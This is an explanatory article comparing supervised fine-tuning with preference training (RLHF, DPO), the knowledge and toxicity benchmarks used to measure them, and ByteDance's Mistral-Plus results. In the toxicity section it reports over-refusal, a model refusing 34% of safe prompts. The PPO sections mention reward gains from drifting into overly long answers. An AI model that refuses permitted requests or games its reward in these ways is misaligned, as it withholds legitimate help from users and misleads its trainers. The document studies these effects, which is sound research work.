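# Harmlessness preference training versus supervised fine-tuning: effects on knowledge and toxicity in language models

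## How a language model is turned into an assistant, and how knowledge and toxicity are measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model holds a lot of information but makes a poor assistant. For example, it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers usually then train the model in two more stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example answers to prompts. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In harmlessness preference training, some or all of the pairs are ranked by which answer does less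 harm.

In March 2024, researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, argued that supervised fine-tuning destroys knowledge the base model had and makes toxic output more likely. They argued that developers could avoid both problems by training the base model directly on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Judging that claim requires some understanding of what each kind of training rewards and how researchers measure knowledge and toxicity.

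### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. Someone writes or collects a good answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the $t$-th token of the answer, given the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Summing the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset. The minus sign means that more probable answers have a lower loss. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6.

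*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work copies. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, collected example answers for about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on them for 16 passes. The loss on held-out answers began to worsen after one pass, the usual sign of overfitting. The team continued training because human ratings kept improving, so the fine-tuning loss is evidently only a rough measure of what people want from an assistant.

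Supervised fine-tuning also includes no information about bad answers. Raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of all the others, but the loss does not specify which of them should become less likely, and a bad answer that shares most of its wording with the good one can become more likely too.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Comparisons supply the missing information. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, its loss is

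$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The term $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It predicts that people will split evenly when the gap is 0, that about 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer when the gap is 1, and that about 95% will when the gap is 3. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

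The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model toward higher scores. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

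The reward pushes the model toward answers that people are expected to like. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model can start producing text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token, and in one variant added a reward for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to offset the loss of general ability that they called an "alignment tax".

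Which copy of the model is frozen matters for the ByteDance claim. In the standard pipeline it is the SFT model, so the penalty keeps the model close to its state after supervised fine-tuning and does nothing to restore what that stage may have erased. If preference training starts from the base model instead, the penalty keeps the model close to the base model.

### Direct preference optimisation

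PPO is cumbersome because it needs several models in memory and fresh samples throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), developed by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective with a single loss on stored preference pairs.

Their derivation is short. For any reward $r$, the model that best solves the KL-penalised objective is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

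$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the best model for that reward. The scaling factor $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. It is easiest to write with a shorthand for how far training has moved an answer's log-probability from its value under the reference model:

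$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The difference in the inner brackets is the margin, the chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's. Each change, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as an implicit reward that the language model assigns. Training uses no separate reward model, and the KL penalty enters only indirectly, through the reference model inside each $\Delta_\theta$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. The gradient of the loss raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. It weights both effects by $\sigma$ applied to the difference in implicit reward, rejected minus chosen, so pairs that the model still orders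 wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

For example, let $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both changes are zero, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 (making it about 7.4 times as likely) and lowers the rejected answer's by 3 (making it about a twentieth as likely). The margin is $2-(-3)=5$, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.5. The loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$, and the weight on the pair falls to $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. The table compares this case with two others and shows how the SFT loss on the chosen answer would have changed.

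| Change in log-probability: chosen, rejected | Margin | DPO loss | Weight on the pair | Change in SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +2, −3 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | −2 |
| +2, +3 | −1 | 0.744 | 0.52 | −2 |
| −1, −6 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | +1 |

When both answers become more likely and the rejected one gains more, the SFT loss improves exactly as much as in the worked example, because it does not directly penalize the rejected answer, while the DPO loss gets worse. The bottom row shows a weakness of DPO. Its loss depends only on the margin, so a model can reach the full margin even as its chosen answer becomes less likely. DPO's gradient weight also shrinks slowly at this $\beta$, falling to 0.1 only when the margin reaches about 22.

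The original form of DPO still relies on SFT. Rafailov and colleagues use an SFT model as the reference if one exists, and otherwise first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers. A comparison of "DPO" with "SFT" is therefore often a comparison of SFT plus DPO with SFT alone, which cannot show whether the supervised stage did harm. Among later losses, KTO does not need preference pairs, and ORPO does not need a reference model.

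### The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons

Many of the relevant experiments use preference data from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A crowdworker wrote a message in a chat window, saw two replies, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters, and picked one to continue the conversation. For the helpfulness half, workers asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke the model into assisting a harmful goal, such as a bank robbery, or into using toxic language, and picked the *more harmful* reply. In both halves of the released data, "chosen" marks the reply that is meant to be better, so in the harmlessness half it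 marks the reply the worker did not pick.

The paper reports 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues gave workers no definition of harm because they wanted to draw on the workers' intuitions. When they later checked a sample, their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. They also came to regret continuing each red-teaming conversation from the worse reply, because the resulting data shows bad behaviour in detail but contains little good behaviour to learn from.

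In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 chosen answers from the harmlessness half. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were chosen because the alternative was worse. The researchers did the labelling themselves, with one person per conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the overall pattern is hard to dispute.

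When both answers in an HH-RLHF pair are harmful, the chosen one may well still be less bad than the other. A preference loss uses this comparison, while SFT on the chosen answers trains the model to copy the harmful answer. If SFT on this data raises toxicity, the data are enough to explain the increase, and the result may not carry over to SFT on carefully written answers.

### Testing knowledge and reasoning

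The usual test of knowledge is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. Small changes in a model's score are best compared with its margin above guessing. A fall from 60% to 55%, for example, removes a seventh of that margin.

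Hendrycks and colleagues end each prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer, and the model generates no text. This method suits base models, because their free-form continuations can be hard to interpret. An assistant, however, may have learned to begin with "The correct answer is" or "Sure", which leaves less probability for the four letters. The most probable letter may then differ from the answer that the assistant would have written out.

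*My Answer is C* (2024) found that scoring instruction-tuned models by the first token "heavily misrepresents" their written answers, is more affected by the wording of the prompt, and is least reliable on sensitive questions, where the model may refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that assistants generally do better on MMLU when scored on the text of their answers. A fine-tuned model can therefore appear to know less than its base model when only the way it begins its replies has changed.

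Format can also lower scores on tests with written answers. GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), is a set of 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that each take two to eight steps. The model writes a solution, and only the final number is graded. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned it to write out its steps, but 5.2% when they fine-tuned it on the same training problems to give the number at once. Fine-tuning on short, chatty answers could plausibly lower a model's mathematics score in a similar way, and the drop would look like lost reasoning ability.

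Distinguishing lost knowledge from a changed answer format therefore takes more than one score. If a drop disappears when the model's written answer is scored, it is a format effect. A drop is much better evidence of lost knowledge if it persists under both scoring methods, across several phrasings of the prompt, and with worked examples before the question.

### Testing conversation

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench to measure how good a model is in conversation, which neither of the other two benchmarks does. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, reasoning and coding, and each question has a follow-up that depends on the first reply. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grades each reply out of ten, and the final score is the average over all 160 replies. Excluding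 ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

GPT-4 is not always a reliable judge, though. When researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. A difference of a few tenths of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence, especially in mathematics.

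One model can score higher than another on knowledge and much lower on conversation. Meta's base model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0% on MMLU (knowledge) and 2.61 on MT-Bench (conversation). The smaller LLaMA-7B, after supervised fine-tuning on about 3,000 selected conversations, scored 37.3% and 5.95. That fine-tuning had more than doubled the 7B model's MT-Bench score, from 2.74, but raised its MMLU score by only two points, from 35.2%. Fine-tuning on a much larger set of conversations raised its MMLU score to 47.1%. Zheng and colleagues trained these models with SFT alone, so the supervised stage does not lower knowledge scores as a rule. The format problem applies here too, this time in the fine-tuned model's favour, because the twelve-point gain may reflect better test-taking rather than new knowledge.

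### Testing toxicity

In this literature, toxicity means rude, hateful or abusive wording. The standard test is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). It uses about 100,000 sentences from web pages, drawn in equal numbers from four bands of toxicity and cut in half. The model continues the first half of each sentence, and a classifier, Perspective API, scores the continuation from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that the text is toxic, which Perspective API defines as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion.

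A model's output varies from sample to sample, so Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt and kept the worst. Averaging the worst scores over all prompts gives the expected maximum toxicity:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \max_{i=1,\dots,K} t(c_{p,i})$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, $c_{p,i}$ is continuation number $i$ of prompt $p$, $K$ is the number of continuations and $t$ is the classifier. A companion figure, the toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Average toxicity is the plain mean. Four continuations with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.75 have an average of 0.25 and a maximum of 0.75, so a model that is rarely but badly toxic looks mild on one measure and alarming on the other.

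The maximum also grows with the number of samples. With no prompt, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. The later benchmark *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses ten continuations of up to 512 tokens, whereas Gehman and colleagues used 25 of up to 20. Absolute values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and comparisons within a paper are safer.

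Base models start out fairly toxic on this test. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the prompts. Further training raises or lowers the expected maximum depending on how toxic the training text is. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on web documents, its expected maximum on the same prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.37 with non-toxic documents and rose to 0.69 with toxic ones. This training used the same next-token loss as SFT, so it seems unlikely that the loss raises toxicity regardless of the data.

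The classifier relies too heavily on individual words, and it overrates the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. Its scores also match human judgment less closely on machine-written text than on human-written text. Their correlation with the researchers' own ratings was 0.65 for GPT-2's output and 0.83 for web documents.

A low toxicity score is weak evidence that a model will refuse to help with something dangerous. Polite instructions for a robbery contain no rude words, and a refusal that quotes a slur to object to it may score high. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons mix the two concerns, since workers could try to elicit either toxic language or harmful assistance, so training on them may improve one more than the other. Careful evaluations measure them separately. For example, the audit *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy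 and colleagues, 2026) scored toxicity with Perspective API on 1,200 of the toxic prompts and measured resistance to harmful requests on a different dataset.

Refusal is also difficult to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on the full HH-RLHF data, using SFT and then DPO. Its measured refusal rate on unsafe prompts was 61%, compared with 0.08% for a version trained only on the helpfulness half. On safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the fully trained model's rate was 34%, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness-only version. Refusing such safe prompts is called over-refusal. However, they detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and many of the apologies were statements that the model had not understood the question.

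## Mistral-Plus: reinforcement learning on harmlessness with no supervised fine-tuning

The ByteDance claim comes from Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Enhancement, Harmlessness, and General Capabilities*. (Chen Zheng, the lead author, is not the Zheng who led the work on MT-Bench.) The team started with Mistral 7B, an open base model with seven billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI. They skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained it with PPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons to make Mistral-Plus, which they mainly compare with Mistral 7B Instruct, the assistant that Mistral AI made from the same base model. The base model had a good deal of ability to lose, since *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that it beat Meta's larger Llama 2 13B on every benchmark tested.

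Mistral-Plus scored almost exactly as well as its base model on knowledge tests, while Mistral Instruct scored far worse, with 29% on MMLU against the base model's 56%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that SFT erodes knowledge and that PPO from the base model preserves it. The result for Mistral-Plus is fairly solid, but a later paper undermines the conclusion about SFT. *Mistral-C2F* (Zheng, Sun and Zhou, June 2024), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, reported a score of 54% for Mistral Instruct on the same test in the same evaluation framework, which removes most of the apparent damage.

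### Two explanations for lost ability

Zheng and colleagues offer two reasons why SFT might erode a base model's abilities. The first is over-specialisation. A base model can often pick up a new task from instructions and a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Fine-tuning on particular tasks improves performance on those tasks but may weaken this general ability. This matters for an assistant because its users ask for hundreds of different things that nobody can list in advance.

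The second reason is data quality. Developers of recent base models carefully filter and curate their pretraining text, and Zheng and colleagues attribute much of these models' strength to this. SFT datasets are smaller, narrower and less consistent, so training on them may pull the model away from good general patterns and toward the quirks of a worse dataset.

Both explanations are plausible, but the paper tests neither. The team could have tested the first by varying the range of tasks in the SFT data, and the second by varying the quality of that data. They trained no SFT model for their result tables.

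The second explanation is also incomplete. HH-RLHF is narrow and uneven, and nearly half of the chosen answers that Chehbouni and colleagues read in its harmlessness portion were harmful. If poor data were enough to erode a model, PPO on this dataset should have done so too. The explanation works only if it also matters that SFT trains the model to copy the dataset's answers, while PPO uses them only to train the reward model.

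The paper also claims that fine-tuned models become more likely to produce toxic text when a prompt invites it. It cites Lee and colleagues for this, but elsewhere describes their work as a study of how DPO avoids toxic output. Because that study's finding is about preference training, the claim that SFT raises toxicity has to rest on the paper's own measurements.

### The reward model

Zheng and colleagues built their reward model from the Mistral base model and trained it on pairs of answers with a margin loss:

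$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; M - r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y_w)$ and $r(x,y_l)$ are the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers, and $M$ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero when the preferred answer leads by at least $M$, and grows linearly as the lead falls below $M$. With $M = 1$, the loss is 0 if the preferred answer leads by 3, 0.5 if it leads by 0.5, 1 if the two answers score the same, and 2 if the rejected answer leads by 1.

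The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, never quite reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the two scores apart, though more weakly as the gap grows. The margin loss is zero for pairs that the model already separates well enough, so only the other pairs affect training. It also has no built-in interpretation as a probability. Zheng and colleagues do not report the value of $M$.

The Mistral-Plus paper calls its reward model a "harmless reward model", but the model was trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons combined. By Anthropic's counts, about 73% of the pairs in the full dataset concern helpfulness. Any benefit of the training may therefore come from either set of comparisons. The paper includes no run with only one set, so it can't show what harmlessness training does by itself.

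Their description of the harmlessness half is also confusing. It says that annotators chose the more harmful response, which they did during collection, but the released labels mark the less harmful response as preferred. A reward model trained on those labels learns to prefer less harmful responses, and the drop in swearing that Zheng and colleagues report suggests that theirs did.

### PPO from the base model

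The team's PPO setup uses an actor and a critic alongside the reward model and the frozen reference model. The actor is the language model being trained, which starts as a copy of the Mistral base model. The critic estimates the expected reward for a partly written answer.

At each token, PPO asks whether the choice turned out better or worse than the critic expected. The difference is the advantage, $A$. The method computes it from one-step errors in the critic's forecast:

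$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

In these formulas $V_t$ is the critic's forecast at token $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that arrives next, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how many later errors count toward the estimate. A larger $\lambda$ relies less on the critic's forecasts but makes the estimate noisier. A positive advantage means that the token should become more likely. The actor then maximises

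$$\min\big(K A,\; \text{clip}(K,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $K$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability before the update, and the clip function holds $K$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Zheng and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and training has made it 1.5 times as likely. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the objective takes 1.2 and gains nothing from raising the probability further. For a bad token, the push likewise stops once its probability has fallen by a fifth. This keeps any single round of updates small.

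The team trained on 16 A100 GPUs with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ for the actor and a tenth of that for the critic. They do not report the number of training steps, the strength of the KL penalty or whether they repeated the run. These omissions matter because a model that training barely changes will keep its knowledge whatever the method. Mistral-Plus did learn to hold a conversation, so training must have changed it somewhat, but its close match with the base model may be due as much to the KL penalty and a low learning rate as to the absence of SFT.

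Zheng and colleagues believed theirs was the first academic work to skip SFT and apply RLHF directly, although Anthropic had run RLHF without human-written demonstrations in 2022.

### Answer length and unstable training

The one practical lesson that Zheng and colleagues single out is that favouring short answers during PPO made training more stable and improved the results. They found that response length was strongly correlated with both the reward and the outcome of training. Large gains in reward were sometimes "unhealthy" because the actor had simply shifted toward very long answers. They don't say how they favoured short answers, such as through a penalty, a cap or the choice of data, and they include no training curves.

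*Mistral-C2F* offers a likely partial explanation. A base model rarely produces the special token that ends a text, and it usually learns to do so during SFT, from short examples that each end with that token. Without SFT, PPO starts from a model that tends to run on, and the reward model has to score rambling text unlike the replies it was trained on.

The discount factor, $\gamma = 0.95$, may also contribute, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Each token counts as one step, and in RLHF the reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the answer. A token 20 places before the end would therefore receive about 36% of the score, and one 100 places before it would receive 0.6%, so the opening of a long answer would get almost no signal about the answer's quality.

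Three months later the same group tried the opposite approach. In *Mistral-C2F* they again ran PPO from the Mistral base model on HH-RLHF, but raised the limit on answer length whenever the reward had levelled off and the critic's predictions were steady. They also removed the end-of-text tokens from the training data and instructed the model not to produce any. The model learned to write long, detailed answers, but it repeated itself so much that the group considered it unusable by itself. Skipping SFT evidently causes a problem that knowledge tests don't measure. The group fixed the repetition by averaging the model's weights with those of Mistral Instruct, a supervised model that could end its answers.

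### Scores on knowledge and reasoning

Zheng and colleagues tested the models on eleven benchmarks. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, these include AGIEval, a collection of admission and qualification exams in English and Chinese; BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks; ARC, a set of grade-school science questions split into easy and challenge sets; HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a description; Winogrande, where it picks the option that best fills a blank; and RACE, a reading test at middle-school and high-school level. The table gives the models' scores in percent. The last column, for Mistral Instruct, comes from *Mistral-C2F*, published in June 2024. *Mistral-C2F* repeats the March scores for the base model and Mistral-Plus unchanged.

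| Benchmark | Base | Mistral-Plus | Instruct (March) | Instruct (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.24 | 56.29 | 29.22 | 53.72 |
| AGIEval, English | 38.13 | 38.36 | 14.75 | 37.13 |
| AGIEval, Chinese | 34.35 | 36.01 | 31.41 | 33.91 |
| BBH | 53.49 | 54.69 | 44.89 | 47.80 |
| ARC, easy | 88.17 | 87.88 | 53.66 | 85.98 |
| ARC, challenge | 70.39 | 70.48 | 50.60 | 72.35 |
| HellaSwag | 38.90 | 49.67 | 15.90 | 61.64 |
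| Winogrande | 57.93 | 58.25 | 54.46 | 57.62 |
| RACE, middle school | 75.97 | 76.81 | 70.06 | 78.83 |
| RACE, high school | 72.13 | 72.56 | 65.61 | 73.67 |
| GSM8K | 39.88 | 45.41 | 42.38 | 46.70 |
| Mean of the eleven | 56.9 | 58.8 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Mistral-Plus and its base model have the same pretraining and took the same tests, so the comparison between them is sound, though limited. Their scores are within two points of each other on nine of the eleven benchmarks, and Mistral-Plus scored 5.5 points higher on GSM8K and 10.8 points higher on HellaSwag. The long-answer model from June was trained with much the same method, and before the averaging it scored 56.34% on MMLU and 45.56% on GSM8K. PPO from the base model on this data seems to leave the measured knowledge intact.

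In the March scores, Mistral Instruct trails the base model on ten benchmarks, including by 27 points on MMLU, 23 on the English AGIEval and almost 35 on ARC-Easy. It leads only on GSM8K, by 2.5 points. That lead would be surprising if SFT had wrecked the model's general ability, because GSM8K requires multi-step arithmetic.

With the June scores, Mistral Instruct beats the base model on five benchmarks and trails on six, and its mean is slightly above that of Mistral-Plus. Without HellaSwag, Mistral-Plus has the highest mean at 59.7, followed by Mistral Instruct at 58.8 and the base model at 58.7. Mistral Instruct's largest remaining loss against the base model is 5.7 points, on BBH. *Mistral-C2F* now describes the decline from the base model as "slight". It gives no reason for the new scores and does not mention that they replace much lower ones.

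### Why Mistral Instruct is a poor stand-in for SFT

Even correct scores for Mistral Instruct could not show what SFT does in general. Mistral AI made that model with its own data and settings, while ByteDance made Mistral-Plus with Anthropic's data and PPO. The models probably differ in many other ways too, and any of these differences could cause a gap between their scores.

A proper control would train the same base model on the same data, with SFT in one arm and PPO in the other. A third arm, with SFT followed by PPO, would show whether reinforcement learning can repair what SFT damages. Zheng and colleagues may have had such a model. The caption of a figure showing one example question mentions a Mistral RLHF model that used the same helpfulness and harmlessness data as Mistral-Plus and apparently went through SFT first, but none of the result tables include it.

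Other assistants built on Mistral 7B also suggest that SFT doesn't have to reduce knowledge much. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model on about 200,000 dialogues generated by an OpenAI model, then applied DPO to comparisons judged by GPT-4. Zephyr scored 61.44% on MMLU on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, compared with 55.38% for Mistral Instruct v0.1. The base model scores about 62% under a similar method, so a pipeline that included a full SFT stage lost roughly one point. Tunstall and colleagues did not train for safety, so their result is evidence about knowledge but not toxicity.

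Mistral AI's own later assistant also shows no sign of general damage. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 scores 63.7% on the ARC challenge set and 84.6% on HellaSwag, while the original base model scores 60.0% and 83.2%. The version numbers differ, so the two may not share exactly the same starting point.

A moderate loss from SFT is still plausible. ByteDance's evaluation framework comes from *GPT-Fathom*, a comparison of several generations of OpenAI models by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), two of whom also worked on Mistral-Plus. SFT raised the original GPT-3's MMLU score from 34.3% to 39.9%. On a much stronger base model, code-davinci-002, it lowered the score from 69.1% to 62.1%. The researchers inferred that SFT helps weak base models more and may impose an alignment tax on strong ones. This seven-point drop is much smaller than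 27 points, though.

### How much of the gap is answer format

*GPT-Fathom* has the model write a free-form answer, which a program then searches for an option letter in brackets, such as (B). If the program finds none, it uses the first character as the answer. A reply that begins "The answer is Paris" is therefore scored as "T", which is always wrong. The researchers chose this method partly because they consider following instructions an ability worth testing, and they note that a model that ignores the format can score zero. They also list missed answers as a limitation.

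The March score on HellaSwag shows that something like this must have happened. Each question has four possible endings, so a model that had lost all its knowledge and guessed would still score 25%, but Mistral Instruct scored 15.9%. If its readable answers were as accurate as guesses, about 64% of its answers (15.9/25) were readable, and the program got nothing usable from the other 36%. If they were more accurate than guesses, the unreadable share was larger. The only other explanation is that the model preferred wrong endings, which seems far-fetched.

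The scoring rules also explain why Mistral Instruct did well on GSM8K but very badly on several other tests. On GSM8K, the program takes the number after the phrase "So the answer is" or, if there is none, the last number in the text. Chatty solutions usually end with the result, so this rule is much more forgiving than the strict one used on those other tests.

Format also affects the scores of base models. The Mistral base model scores 38.9% on HellaSwag in the ByteDance table and 83.2% in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* In *GPT-Fathom*, code-davinci-002 scored 39.2% on this test with no examples in the prompt, 56.4% with one and 73.4% with ten. Its supervised version scored 53.3%, 64.9% and 66.4%, so SFT raised the score by 14 points with no examples but lowered it by 7 with ten. The 10.8-point gain of Mistral-Plus on HellaSwag probably also reflects tidier answers. The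 long-answer model from June, which tended to run on, scored only 28.7%.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for both Mistral models under the original MMLU method, which compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The table shows these scores beside ByteDance's. The last column gives the base model's lead over Mistral Instruct as a share of its lead over random guessing.

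| Source | Scoring method | Base | Instruct | Gap | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, March 2024 | Written answer | 56.24 | 29.22 | 27.0 | 86% |
| *Mistral-C2F*, June 2024 | Written answer | 56.24 | 53.72 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Letter probability | 62.36 | 53.95 | 8.4 | 23% |

Three measurements of Mistral Instruct, including the one on the Open LLM Leaderboard, fall between 53.7% and 55.4%. The March score is about 25 points below all of them. If the gap of 8.4 points under letter scoring is real, then 18.6 of the original 27.0 points, or 69%, came from format. If the June gap of 2.5 points is closer to the truth, format accounts for 91%. So format probably explains between two thirds and nine tenths of the apparent loss of knowledge.

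The cause of the March failure is unknown. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, and Mistral Instruct may have received the test questions without them. Missing markers would not have affected the base model or Mistral-Plus if neither had learned to rely on them. The ByteDance papers do not describe how they formatted the prompts for Mistral Instruct. They also omit its version number, although their MT-Bench score for it matches the one that Tunstall and colleagues list for v0.1.

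The gap that remains under letter scoring is also uncertain. Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes to a test could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking of eleven. When they shuffled the answer options in three MMLU subjects, the Mistral base model rose from 39.0% to 40.0% and Mistral Instruct fell from 35.0% to 33.3%, which widened the gap from 4.0 points to 6.7 on the same questions. These subjects contain only a few hundred questions, so part of the change is noise. Mistral Instruct also showed a stronger bias toward particular answer positions or letters, and some of its remaining deficit may come from this bias rather than from missing knowledge.

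### Conversation

On MT-Bench, Mistral-Plus scored 6.92 and Mistral Instruct 6.84. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a sign of better conversation, but the difference is tiny. It comes to about 13 points over 160 replies, each graded out of ten, and GPT-4 could easily produce a gap that size by grading a handful of replies differently. The result does show that PPO can turn a base model into a competent assistant without example answers to copy.

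The paper also incorrectly states that Mistral-Plus beat all other 7B models on this benchmark. Tunstall and colleagues had reported 7.34 for Zephyr in October 2023. Zephyr started from the same base model and went through SFT before DPO.

In one conversation reported by Zheng and colleagues, both models summarised a text, but Mistral Instruct then struggled to convert it to YAML, a plain-text data format. They attribute this to forgetting caused by SFT, but they do not show that the base model could have done the conversion, so the example can't establish that anything was forgotten. Mistral-Plus also makes mistakes. When told to sort four essay questions into categories without any extra words, in an example from the paper's appendix, it named the categories correctly but then answered all four questions.

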